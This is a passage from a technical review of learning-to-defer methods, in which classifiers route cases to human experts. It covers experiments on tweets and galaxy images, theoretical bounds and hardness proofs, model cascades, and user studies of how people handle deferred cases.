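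A hospital could create this mismatch by installing a new classifier and leaving the old deferral rule in place. An imperfect rule has a similar effect, and every rule for new patients is imperfect. The one-number model from the previous section gives an idea of how much error a specialised classifier can tolerate. At a cap of 0.5, the specialised model predicts 0 and leaves the second half of the cases to the expert, whose loss on them is 0.01. Suppose the rule wrongly keeps a fraction ε of that half. The specialised model has a loss of 1 on each of those cases and the ordinary model has a loss of 0.25 on every case it keeps, so the two system losses are

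specialised: 0.5 · [ε + 0.01 · (1 − ε)]

ordinary: 0.5 · 0.25 + 0.5 · [0.25 · ε + 0.01 · (1 − ε)]

They are equal at ε = 1/3. The hospital would be better off with the specialised model if the rule wrongly keeps less than a third of the expert's cases, and with the ordinary model if it keeps more.

### Tweets and galaxies

For the other two tests, Okati and colleagues needed data with several human answers per case, which they found in few public datasets. Hatespeech contains 24,783 tweets with words typical of hate speech. Three to five paid annotators labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive or neither. The other dataset was Galaxy Zoo, which Wilder and colleagues had also used, but with two classes instead of five, "early type" (smooth and round) and "spiral". At least 30 volunteers classified each image. The researchers used a random 10,000 of the 61,577 images to keep the computation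 manageable, and found similar results in other random subsets.

The classifier for tweets was a three-layer convolutional network that received each tweet as a list of 100 numbers. The classifier for galaxies was a 50-layer residual network. For both tasks, the second network, which imitates the final assignment, had the same design as the classifier. Training used 60% of the data, validation 20% and testing 20%.

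The researchers used the majority answer as the correct label. They calculated the expert's log loss on a case from the share of annotators who gave that answer, so a tweet on which two of three annotators agreed had an expert loss of 0.41. When the system deferred a test case, they drew one of the stored answers at random.

They compared five methods:

| Method | What the classifier trains on | Which cases go to the expert |
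|---|---|---|
| Differentiable triage | The cases it keeps | Those the second network picks |
| Full automation triage | All cases | Those a second network picks, trained in the same way |
| Score-based triage | All cases | Those where the classifier is least confident, always as many as the cap allows |
| Confidence-based triage | Cases where it is confident relative to the annotators' average accuracy | Those where its confidence is below that average, up to the cap |
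| Surrogate-based triage | All cases, with "defer" as an extra class | Those where "defer" beats every label, up to the cap |

Full automation triage is the most useful comparison, because it differs from differentiable triage only in how the classifier trains. The score-based method stands in for the method of Raghu and colleagues but is weaker, because it ignores the human entirely. The comparison omits the gated loss of Madras and colleagues. It also omits the method of Wilder and colleagues, which Okati and colleagues say they could not reproduce from the published details.

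Differentiable triage had a lower test error than the other methods at most deferral caps. Its best results came at a cap of 0.8 on Hatespeech and 0.6 on Galaxy Zoo. The paper plots the errors as curves, on axes from about 10% to 20% for Hatespeech and about 17% to 23% for Galaxy Zoo.

These were also the lowest errors that any method reached at any cap. The classifier answers everything at a cap of 0, while score-based triage sends everything to the annotators at a cap of 1, so the right-hand end of its curve is the annotators' own error. The best pair had a lower error than either the classifier or the annotators alone, which is evidence of complementarity.

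The best cap is below 1, which also points to a weakness, since a looser cap only adds options. The training loop may have got stuck, as it does in the one-number model, or the second network may have made more mistakes.

The lead could also be due to chance. The Galaxy Zoo test set has 2,000 images, so an error rate near 18% has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The plot's scale covers only about six points, and the paper gives no uncertainty for the curves. A lead at most of the caps is therefore moderate evidence that specialising helped, but doesn't show by how much.

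The curves also plot error against the cap, not against the share of test cases the system actually deferred. That share could exceed the cap, because the cut-off for the second network's output was set on validation data. The supplement gives cut-offs between 0.21 and 0.37 for Galaxy Zoo, but 0 for Hatespeech at every cap from 0.4 to 1. The network's output is always above 0, so a cut-off of exactly 0 would defer every tweet. The 0 is probably rounded, since the same figure shows some tweets staying with the classifier. Still, if the annotators are more accurate than the classifier, deferring more cases than the cap allows would lower the error even if the classifier hadn't specialised.

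### A later test of the same data

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, ran seven methods on both collections, including a version of differentiable triage. For each case, they drew one annotator's answer to serve as the expert's. They then scored the annotator and the classifier as right or wrong on each deferred case and averaged the annotator's score minus the classifier's. This average is the gain in accuracy on the deferred cases. Multiplying it by the share of cases deferred gives the gain for the whole system.

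On Hatespeech, the most accurate system gained about 3 percentage points of accuracy by deferring the tenth of tweets it ranked highest for deferral. The annotators were 29.5 points more accurate than the classifier on those tweets but only 1.9 points more accurate over all tweets, so deferring every tweet would have raised accuracy less.

On Galaxy Zoo, the classifier was more accurate than the annotators overall. Deferring a tenth of the images raised the best system's accuracy on those images by 9.6 points, and deferring a fifth raised it by 6.8 points. In each case, accuracy across all images rose by roughly 1 point. Neither gain was statistically significant after a strict correction for the study's hundreds of tests, and the effect turned negative when the system deferred more than about a third of the images. Palomba and colleagues concluded that deferring would not improve on full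 automation here.

This weakens the case for complementarity on Galaxy Zoo. It is less informative about specialising, because the analysis holds the classifier fixed and measures only what the deferrals add.

### How the losses moved apart

Okati and colleagues also tracked the classifier's loss on 500 randomly chosen training cases from each collection, with a cap of 0.4 for tweets and 1 for galaxies. After the first round, the loss was similar across cases. In later rounds it fell on the kept cases, sometimes to a tiny fraction of its earlier value, but ended up high on the deferred cases. The average training loss was also much lower at caps of 0.4 and above than at small caps.

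Specialising should produce this pattern, but part of it would appear anyway. The rule defers the cases where the classifier does worst compared with the expert, so even an ordinary classifier would have high losses on the deferred cases and a lower average loss on the easier ones it keeps. The widening gap from round to round is better evidence of specialising, but it was measured on training cases, which a large network can memorise. The comparison with full automation triage on test data avoids both problems.

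The second network had a harder task. Its training loss fell over ten rounds, but for tweets the plot's loss axis covers only 0.50 to 0.62. If 40% of the training cases go to the expert, a network that ignores the tweet and always outputs 0.4 has a loss of 0.67. The second network therefore seems to have learned to imitate only a modest part of the assignment. On test data it did send the annotators the cases where the classifier's loss was high relative to theirs, and the test errors already include its mistakes. The method keeps its advantage over full automation triage despite this weakness, because full automation triage relies on the same kind of imitation.

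### Annotators who set their own exam

The annotators who play the expert also determine the correct label, which makes them look more accurate than they are. Suppose three people label a tweet by guessing at random among the three labels. All three agree in 1/9 of cases, two agree in 6/9 and nobody agrees in 2/9. A randomly drawn guesser then matches the "correct" label with a probability of

1/9 · 1 + 6/9 · 2/3 + 2/9 · 1/3 = 0.63

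The guesser would score 0.33 against an independent label. With 30 volunteers and two labels, the effect is much smaller, and random guessers would score about 57% instead of 50%.

The design also rules out the kind of mistake that matters most in medicine, such as a radiologist regularly missing one kind of pneumonia. The majority answer counts as correct and, with two labels, has at least half of the votes. On any galaxy, the expert's loss therefore can't exceed 0.69, and a typical volunteer is right at least as often as wrong. If most volunteers share a misconception, it becomes the correct answer, and a classifier that avoids it is marked wrong.

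On Hatespeech with a cap of 1, the rule sent the annotators practically every tweet. The labels gave the annotators too large an advantage for this result to support Okati and colleagues' suggestion that people were more accurate than the classifier throughout the data. The best caps of 0.8 and 0.6 are doubtful for the same reason. The comparison between the two ways of training the classifier is more reliable, since both systems used the same labels and the same annotators. The later test by Palomba and colleagues doesn't solve the problem, because it also takes its Galaxy Zoo labels from the majority vote.

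### Three votes or thirty

The method needs an estimate of the expert's loss on each training case. Thirty votes give a fairly good estimate, but three do not. For example, if 80% of all possible annotators would call a tweet "offensive" and 20% would call it "neither", the expert's true loss is 0.22. There is a 51% chance that three annotators all say "offensive", which gives an estimated loss of 0, and a 38% chance that only two do, which gives an estimate of 0.41. In the remaining 10% of draws, "neither" wins the vote and the correct label changes.

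Whether a training case is kept or deferred can therefore depend on who happened to vote. Most workplaces have even less information, because only one person answers each case. Mozannar and colleagues later tested the method with one answer per case, and it did much worse in some settings. None of this affects the artificial experiment, because its correct answers come from a formula rather than votes.

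Drawing a random vote also turns the expert into an average of many people. A particular doctor may be excellent at one kind of case and poor at another, and a specialised classifier could exploit this. Averaging blurs such differences, so results on the two collections may understate how much a classifier could gain by specialising around one well-studied expert.

### Stored answers in place of people

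Nobody in these experiments was given a deferred case to answer. Okati and colleagues wrote that trials in a real application would be valuable. They also left open how well the method generalises from training data to new cases, and what happens when people answer every case after seeing the classifier's prediction.

Stored answers can replace live ones only if people would answer a deferred case as they would have when the answers were collected. How the system presents the case affects their answers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, in an experiment with wildlife photographs, that participants were less accurate on deferred images when they also saw the model's prediction.

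The mix of deferred cases matters too. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed 226 people 150 Galaxy Zoo images each and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. They took the images from those a deferral system had passed on, after removing unclear ones. Depending on the participant's group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the galaxies were smooth. All groups saw images from the same pools, and participants got no feedback.

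Participants correctly identified 79% of the smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half and 62% when they made up nine tenths. In both unbalanced groups, participants who had given the same answer many times in a row were more likely to be wrong when they switched. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expect a balanced mix and begin to doubt a long run of identical answers, though they call this analysis exploratory. The participants were members of the public who had received a few minutes of instruction, so trained experts might react differently.

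A classifier that defers a whole type of case could leave volunteers with a lopsided mix of this kind. If it deferred nearly all smooth galaxies, the volunteers' accuracy on those galaxies might drop by ten points, as it did between the balanced and the mostly smooth groups. The test error would not include this drop, because a randomly drawn stored vote would still have the old accuracy.

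## From 2022: how much specialising can gain and what it costs

By 2021 several experiments had found gains from specialising, but there was no theory of how large those gains could be. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022) supplied one in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* by comparing the best possible solutions from separate and joint training. Other researchers asked what an organisation gives up when its classifier specialises, and whether people answer deferred cases as well as their past records suggest.

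### A worst-case gap that shrinks with capacity

The theorem measures capacity by the *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way when there are two labels. For example, a classifier that predicts pneumonia whenever the opacity of a lung is above an adjustable cut-off can label any one X-ray either way. But no cut-off can label an X-ray with an opacity of 0.3 sick and one with an opacity of 0.7 healthy, so its VC dimension is 1. A linear classifier that uses ten measurements has a VC dimension of 11.

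Write d_H for the VC dimension of the classifier and d_R for that of the deferral rule. For any choice of classifier and rule classes, there is some combination of data and expert for which joint training beats separate training by the widest margin in system error. Let Δ be that margin for the classes that keep it smallest, among all classes with the given capacities. Charusaie and colleagues proved that

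1/(d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R/d_H

The cut-off classifier can produce a gap of this size. In an invented example, 49% of X-rays have an opacity of 0.3 and show pneumonia, while the other 51% have an opacity of 0.7 and are healthy. The best cut-off for all cases is above 0.7, so the classifier labels every X-ray healthy and is wrong on 49%. If the radiologist is right only about the 0.7 X-rays, no deferral rule can help, because the classifier and the radiologist are both wrong about the 0.3 X-rays. Joint training would put the cut-off below 0.3, so that the classifier labels every X-ray sick. It is then right about the 0.3 X-rays, and the rule sends the others to the radiologist. The system error falls from 49% to zero, and this drop is close to the lower bound of 1/2 on the gap for d_H = 1.

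For a linear classifier with ten measurements, the lower bound is 1/12, or about 0.083, so for some combination of data and expert, separate training adds about 8 percentage points of system error. If the rule is linear in the same ten measurements, the upper bound is 11/11 = 1, which is no restriction. With the same rule and a classifier whose VC dimension is a million, the lower and upper bounds are 0.000001 and 0.000011.

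The upper bound holds only for the best-chosen classes of a given capacity. A class can have a high VC dimension because it is very flexible on inputs that never occur, and still behave like a single cut-off on the ones that do. The lower bound holds for every class, but only for the least favourable data. If a straight line perfectly separates sick from healthy patients, for example, a linear classifier has no gap. The theorem also assumes exact optimisation with unlimited data, so it doesn't describe a large network trained on a few thousand X-rays.

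Charusaie and colleagues call the theorem a worst-case statement. They checked the trend on CIFAR-10, using Mozannar and Sontag's simulated expert, who knew five of the ten classes. As they enlarged a small convolutional classifier and kept the capacity of the rule fixed, the advantage of joint training shrank. Wilder and colleagues had seen much the same with their networks for tissue slides. The theorem concerns only whether a classifier's training has to take its human partner into account. A large classifier may still need that partner, who can have information it lacks.

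### Most cases have no expert answer

A hospital may have 1,000 X-rays that a particular radiologist has read independently, and another 100,000 with correct labels that she has not read. Joint training in its basic form requires her reading of every case, so it can use only the 1,000. Separate training can fit the classifier to the 100,000 and reserve the 1,000 for training the deferral rule.

Charusaie and colleagues derived upper limits on how far each method falls short of the best pair. Both limits include the classifier's *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels on a sample of a given size. This complexity typically shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of cases without an expert answer for separate training and the number with an expert answer for joint training. In this hospital, the term would be ten times smaller for separate training.

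The comparison assumes that the model class contains the ideal ordinary classifier, so specialising brings no benefit. The limits therefore measure only the disadvantage of joint training. The choice is harder for a small classifier with few expert answers, because joint training suits its limited capacity, but having so little data is a reason to train separately.

In their CIFAR-10 test, separate training did better than joint training when only a small share of the images had expert answers. The researchers also tried training a classifier on all the images and then continuing with joint training on those with expert answers. This did better than joint training alone, but it still did worse than separate training when expert answers were scarcest.

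Choosing which cases the expert reads can reduce the number of answers needed from her. Suppose she is right whenever some measurement is below an unknown value and wrong above it. Each question about a case in the middle of the remaining range halves that range, so ten questions locate the value to within about a thousandth of the original range. Charusaie and colleagues extended this idea to more complicated patterns. Their method keeps a set of possible descriptions of the expert's errors, and she reads only the cases on which these descriptions differ. It then uses one of the descriptions that fit her answers to fill in the missing ones, and trains the classifier and the deferral rule jointly on all the labelled cases.

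To bring the system error below ε, this method needs a number of expert answers that grows with log(1/ε), while random selection needs roughly 1/ε². The guarantee requires that a perfect pair exists and that some function in the chosen class predicts all the expert's errors. A radiologist who is right about 85% of a group of similar-looking images doesn't meet the second condition.

### Advice, absence and records from difficult cases

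*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) explains why a company might not want a specialised classifier even if it lowers the system loss. Its example is fraud detection for online shops. A model screens thousands of purchases a day, and human analysts review perhaps 5% of them, usually those where the model is least confident.

The analysts see the model's score and treat it as one piece of evidence. A specialised classifier has learned little about the purchases it defers, so its score on them is useless as advice. A company could run an ordinary classifier alongside it to score these purchases. Alternatively, advice can be one of the system's options, as in *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024), where the system answers each case alone, hands it to an expert, or combines its own prediction with an expert's. The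 classifier then has to be useful on the shared cases too, so it can give up on fewer cases.

Losing the advice may matter less than it seems, since people tend to rely on the machine at the wrong times. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists did worse when they saw the AI's uncertain predictions, and systems often defer such cases. Fraud analysts may use scores better, but Leitão and colleagues report no measurements of this.

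Their next objection is that the system fails when the analysts are unavailable. In the example of the four invented X-rays from the beginning, when the radiologist is present, the system loss is 0.19 with the specialised classifier and 0.25 with the ordinary one. Without her, the losses are 1.56 and 0.65. If she is away more than about 6% of the time, the ordinary classifier has the lower average loss. A hospital can avoid this problem by keeping both classifiers, though it then has a second model to train and maintain. While she is away, the specialised classifier can answer A and C and the ordinary one B and D, for a loss of 0.59.

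The hardest objection to answer is that joint training needs an expert's answer for every training case, and analysts hired to review 5% of purchases can't review them all. Mozannar and Sontag had filled in missing answers with a model of the expert, but that works only if the reviewed cases resemble the rest, and fraud analysts review the difficult ones. Once deployed, the system collects analysts' answers only for the purchases it defers, so the company can't retrain it on its own records when fraudsters change their methods.

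Leitão and colleagues recommended training the classifier first, fixing it, and then learning only who should answer each case. They wrote that work after Madras and colleagues had not considered this approach, although both comparisons from 2020 had included separate training. They also expected it to remove the need for a human answer on every case. The classifier can be trained without human answers, but the deferral rule still needs some, and if those all come from difficult purchases, it has to extrapolate to how well analysts would do on easy ones.

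Sometimes the correct label is missing as well. A shop that declines a purchase never finds out whether it was fraudulent. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) replace labels with records of people's decisions and the outcomes. A lender's records, for example, contain the profit at the interest rate it offered but not at any other rate. They use such records to jointly train an AI that chooses actions and a rule that routes each case to the AI or a person. Joint training without correct labels is possible only if people made different choices in similar cases. If every applicant of some type received the same rate, the records contain no outcomes for that type at a different rate.

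### Filling in the missing answers

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) estimates the missing expert answers during training. Each expert has a network that learns to imitate them, and a gate gives each expert and the classifier a probability of being chosen. Training uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current networks to estimate each missing answer and the probability that each expert or the classifier should handle the case. The second trains the networks and the gate on those estimates and on the answers the experts gave.

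The researchers removed varying shares of the experts' answers from several datasets. The table gives the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, multiplied by 100, which is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage as a percentage. The simple method chooses only among the experts who answered.

| Dataset | Method | None missing | 30% missing | 50% missing | 70% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
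| CIFAR-100 photographs, two simulated experts | Simple | 75.4 | 72.8 | 70.8 | 67.7 |
| | Estimated answers | 75.4 | 73.3 | 72.1 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang tissue images, two human experts | Simple | 89.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| | Estimated answers | 89.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 88.4 |
| MiceBone microscope images, eight human experts | Simple | 79.6 | 79.7 | 80.3 | 81.3 |
| | Estimated answers | 79.6 | 83.5 | 83.7 | 83.1 |

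Estimating the answers helped on all three datasets whenever some were missing, most of all on MiceBone with 30% missing. On MiceBone, both methods did better with missing answers than with complete ones. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images, so that complete answers led the gate to favour the wrong expert.

These results address only part of the objection. The researchers removed answers at random, whereas a company's missing answers are mostly those for easy cases. Their classifier also trains on the correct label of every case at full weight, and they note that it could equally be trained beforehand. The missing answers affect only the choice of who responds. The method can therefore learn to defer from incomplete records, but its classifier doesn't specialise.

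Nguyen and colleagues address another complaint by Leitão and colleagues, that a system may send everything to the best analyst. They set a minimum and maximum share of cases for each expert. They tested this on the Chaoyang images with three experts, the best of whom was right 99% of the time. The classifier kept a quarter of the images. Without limits on the experts, the best one received almost half of all the images and the system was 97.4% accurate. When the experts had equal workloads, it was 96.4% accurate. The difference might be smaller in a hospital, since the calculation doesn't account for the best expert getting tired. Nguyen and colleagues mention a radiologist who made a misdiagnosis on a day when he read 162 cases, against an average of 50.

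### How people answer deferred cases

Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether people are as accurate on deferred cases as they are outside a deferral system. They asked 196 people to classify 20 distorted photographs each. Two groups received photographs that a system had deferred, and only one of them knew it. The informed group was right 84.5% of the time and the other 83.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

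A third group, working without the system, was right only 67.1% of the time. The researchers concluded that delegation improves people's performance. But this group saw photographs from the whole test set, while the others saw those that the system predicted people would classify well, so the choice of photographs could explain the entire gap.

The system was 80.0% accurate, compared with 75.8% for the classifier alone. The classifier would have been right on 60% of the deferred photographs, so these figures imply that the system deferred about 17% of all photographs. This is good evidence of complementarity with real people. It required no specialising, because Hemmer and colleagues trained the classifier separately, as Raghu and colleagues had for eye disease.

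Telling people about the deferral did improve accuracy in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. The study asked 198 participants to judge whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. A model had deferred all 80 photographs, but the accompanying message varied. Accuracy was 58.4% with no message and 61.9% when the message mentioned only the deferral. The researchers suggest that participants told of the deferral expected a difficult photograph and concentrated harder.

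The same experiment helps explain why showing a deferred prediction does harm. When the model was right, seeing its prediction without any mention of deferral raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points. When it was wrong, seeing the prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 points. People already tended to agree with the model where it was right, so there were fewer answers that its correct predictions could improve.

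Who decides on the handover also matters. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* that joint performance improved when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI.

The largest warning comes from a medical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, in which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians written cases based on 45 patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and the clinicians chose treatments for each. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a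 message that the model "defers to you".

The table gives the clinicians' results on the conditions for which the AI's prediction was withheld or would have been.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Harmful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated among those who needed treatment | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated among those who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

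Withholding bad predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments they would have caused, but clinicians left 42% of sick patients untreated, compared with 31% without AI. That increase was statistically significant, while the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken the missing prediction as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed that it didn't mean this. The predictions still shown for other conditions may also have distracted them. The share of sick patients left untreated rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to test this difference formally.

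In this study the system withheld some predictions about a patient and showed others, rather than handing over the whole case. The cases without AI also always came first, so tiredness may have contributed to the higher miss rate under deferral. Even so, a change of this size can reverse a deferral decision. Suppose a classifier misses 36% of the sick patients in some group. Deferring looks better if clinicians miss their usual 31%, but the classifier does better if they miss 42%, as they did under deferral. A hospital that discovers this can return the cases to an ordinary classifier, but a specialised one may no longer be able to handle them.

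### Training only the rule

Researchers can avoid relying on stored answers by measuring people while they use the system. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It comes from the group that developed differentiable triage, but it leaves the AI unchanged. In its game, players fight a wildfire by choosing which burning tile to treat next. An AI agent trained in advance scores the tiles, and the player may choose only among those whose score is close enough to the best one. A number, ε, sets how close, from 0, which leaves the player practically no choice, to 1, which makes every tile available.

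The researchers tuned ε on the rewards that players actually earned, so the result includes any effect of the restriction on the players' behaviour. Among 1,600 participants, those with the system's help did about 30% better than those playing alone and more than 2% better than the agent. They improved on the agent without any change to its training, even though it was much better than unaided players.

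In deferral itself, many researchers have also gone back to fixed classifiers. The classifier then counts as one more expert whose answers can't change, and training concerns only the choice between them. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, give the standard loss for this problem:

L = − sum over choices j of [ (C − c_j) · log f_j ]

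In this formula, c_j is the cost of choice j on a training case, meaning its error plus any fee, C is an upper limit on these costs, and f_j is the fraction that the rule's network gives to that choice. At the minimum, each fraction is proportional to C minus the choice's average cost, so the choice with the lowest average cost gets the largest fraction. If the classifier is wrong on 30% of similar X-rays and the radiologist on 40%, with no fees and C = 1, the fractions are 0.7/1.3 = 0.54 for the classifier and 0.6/1.3 = 0.46 for the radiologist, so the classifier answers. This loss omits the term for the correct label, which made the classifier keep fitting cases it had already deferred in the extra-class loss of 2020.

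If the average of this loss is within u of its minimum, the system loss is guaranteed to be within 2√(C·u) of the best that any rule could achieve with these experts. With C = 1, a gap of 0.01 from the minimum puts the system loss within 0.2 of the best, and a gap of 0.0001 puts it within 0.02. But the best rule for a fixed classifier can be worse than the best pair of classifier and rule, as it is for the single cut-off.

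Montreuil and colleagues use this setting to also choose what information the expert sees. Suppose one radiologist is wrong on 20% of certain X-rays, or 10% with the patient's history, and obtaining the history carries a penalty equal to 5 points of error. Another is wrong on 17% either way. The best choice is the first radiologist with the history, for a total loss of 0.15, although she is the worse of the two without it. Here the advice given to the expert, such as the history, comes from separate sources, so it doesn't depend on what the classifier has learned.

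A fixed classifier is also convenient when the experts change, since engineers then have to update only the deferral rule. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (2024) trains a deferral rule that can adapt to an expert absent from its training data, using a small set of that expert's past answers. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) replaces training for deferral with conformal prediction, which gives a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. This approach works with any model and any experts.

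Some recent work combines the two parts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) uses one linear model that scores every label and every expert, and it keeps learning as cases arrive. Experts may come and go, and their accuracy may drift. The model chooses the label or available expert with the highest score. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right, so it must sometimes choose at random to learn about the alternatives, which in a hospital would mean occasionally giving a random diagnosis.

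Over T cases, this method's total loss is guaranteed to exceed that of the best fixed linear model chosen in hindsight by at most an amount proportional to T^(2/3). The bound on the average excess per case therefore shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), and reducing this bound to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. Under a stronger assumption about the model's scores, a hundred times as many are enough.

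### Small models that hand over to larger ones

The capacity argument for specialising is weak for large pretrained models. A network with billions of parameters can easily apply one cut-off to adults and another to children. It may still make mistakes because it has too little relevant data, and joint training with few expert answers makes that problem worse. The argument is stronger for small models, which companies use because they are cheap and fast. In a *cascade*, a small language model answers the easy questions and passes the others to a larger one.

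A larger model is in some ways a better partner for a specialised classifier than a person. It can give an answer for every training example, so none are missing. It also doesn't get tired or need the small model's advice. But it can still be unavailable, for example when the small model runs on a phone that loses its connection.

Cascade-aware training, published by Google researchers in 2024, takes the larger model into account when training the small one. Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The small model's loss excludes every token that neither model predicts correctly, so the small model doesn't use capacity on tokens that are too hard for both. But the loss includes the tokens that only the larger model gets right, whereas the gated loss would give these little weight because the larger model can handle them.

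Gatekeeper, a method from 2025, fine-tunes a small model that has already had ordinary training. It uses the usual log loss on cases the model gets right, and on cases the model gets wrong it pushes the model towards giving every answer the same probability. The model becomes less confident about these cases instead of learning to answer them, so a cut-off on its confidence can pass them on. A weight balances the two parts of the loss, and shifting it towards the wrong answers can make the small model less accurate by itself.

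This is a kind of specialising, but the small model gives up the cases it finds hard, whether or not the larger model does better on them. Chow's rule has the same weakness, since it also ignores who receives the rejected case. Neither method trains a small model to give up the cases its partner handles well, even though a cascade has all the data needed to do so.

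## 2023: failure where a perfect division exists

The theory from 2022 compares the best solutions of separate and joint training and assumes that training can find them. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar and colleagues asked whether any method finds a perfect division when one exists. They proved that the search can be infeasible even for the simplest models. They also generated data with a known perfect division, and most of the older methods missed it, with differentiable triage performing worst.

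### Two straight boundaries

Suppose that each case consists of d measurements and has the label 0 or 1. A linear classifier multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds up the results and answers 1 if the total is positive. A straight boundary separates its two answers, and the points on one side of it form a *half-space*. A linear deferral rule defers every case on one side of its own straight boundary. Mozannar and colleagues assume that some linear classifier and linear deferral rule together make no errors. This means that the expert is right about every deferred case, and a straight boundary separates the 1s from the 0s among the remaining cases. The expert's answers can otherwise follow any pattern, and the labels of the deferred cases may have nothing to do with the measurements.

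Without an expert, a straight boundary that separates the labels is easy to find if one exists. Each training case puts one linear condition on the weights, since the weighted total must be positive for a 1 and negative for a 0. Linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many such conditions at once, finds suitable weights quickly.

With an expert, the conditions depend on whether the expert is right. If the expert is wrong about a case, the rule must keep it and the classifier must answer it correctly. Linear programming can handle this because both conditions must hold. If the expert is right, either the rule must defer the case or the classifier must answer it correctly, and linear programming can't handle an either-or condition. Using it would require choosing one of the two for each such case, and 50 such cases allow 2^50 combinations, about 10^15.

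A straight boundary cannot produce most of these combinations. If each case has two measurements, a line can divide 1,000 cases in at most about a million ways, so a computer could try every possible deferral rule. With 30 measurements, the number of possible divisions can exceed 10^57.

### An expert who always answers 0

The hardness proof uses an expert who answers 0 whatever the case is.

| Deferral rule | Classifier's answer | System's answer |
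|---|---|---|
| Keeps the case | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the case | 0 | 0 |
| Defers the case | 1 | 0 |
| Defers the case | 0 | 0 |

The system outputs 1 only where the rule keeps the case and the classifier outputs 1, which is the intersection of two half-spaces. Any two half-spaces can be used for the rule and the classifier, and the system then makes the same errors as a predictor that outputs 1 exactly on their intersection. So finding a good classifier and rule for this expert is the same problem as learning an intersection of two half-spaces from labelled points.

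Khot and Saket (2008), in *On Hardness of Learning Intersection of Two Halfspaces*, had already proved that problem hard. Even if some intersection of two half-spaces classifies every point correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find one that does noticeably better than chance, unless NP = RP. (An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check, and RP is the class that fast algorithms can solve with random choices and a small chance of missing a "yes". Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.)

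Mozannar and colleagues proved that, for any ε above 0, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to find a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule with a system error of 1/2 − ε or less whenever a perfect pair exists, unless NP = RP. An algorithm with this guarantee for every expert would also have it for the expert who always answers 0, and so would solve the older problem. With this expert, an error of 1/2 or less requires no learning. Deferring every case is right for all the 0s, and keeping every case and answering 1 is right for all the 1s, so one of the two is right at least half the time.

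In *Learning Functions of Halfspaces*, Alman, Patel and Servedio (2026) describe the difficulty as credit assignment. A label of 0 means that the point lies outside at least one half-space, but it doesn't show which. When the expert always answers 0, the data therefore don't show whether the rule should defer the case or the classifier should answer 0 itself. Khot and Saket's result covers any function of a fixed number of half-spaces, so a slightly more flexible rule, such as one that defers when one linear score is higher than two others, doesn't avoid the problem.

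### What the theorem means for gradient descent

The theorem is about the worst case, and the data that make the problem hard are highly artificial. Khot and Saket start from a puzzle in which every node of a network needs a label compatible with its neighbours' labels. They translate it into pairs of clusters, one of positive points and one of negative points, that almost touch. A boundary that separates many of these pairs must put most of its weight on a few coordinates, which can be used to find a good solution to the puzzle. Learning the half-spaces would therefore mean solving the puzzle, which is NP-hard.

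In a remark, they add that a slightly richer model can handle their data easily. The two boundaries in the perfect solution are parallel, so the positive points lie in a slab between them, and a single condition on a squared total describes that slab. Linear programming can find a suitable quadratic formula quickly. A classifier that uses squares and products of the measurements could then answer every case without the expert. Finding two half-spaces is hard even when a different kind of model can easily reach low error.

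Learning an intersection of two half-spaces is feasible for many kinds of data. Patel and Vempala (2026), in *Tight Bounds for Learning Polyhedra with a Margin*, list polynomial-time algorithms for points spread evenly over a ball and for points with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Other algorithms work if every point is at least some distance, called the margin, from the boundaries, and the margin does not shrink as the number of measurements, n, grows. A shrinking margin is not enough, because Khot and Saket's construction still works when the margin is proportional to 1/n². *Intersection of Halfspaces* cites their result as showing that the problem remains hard with a margin. The algorithms above are for intersections, so they do not automatically solve the deferral problem for every expert.

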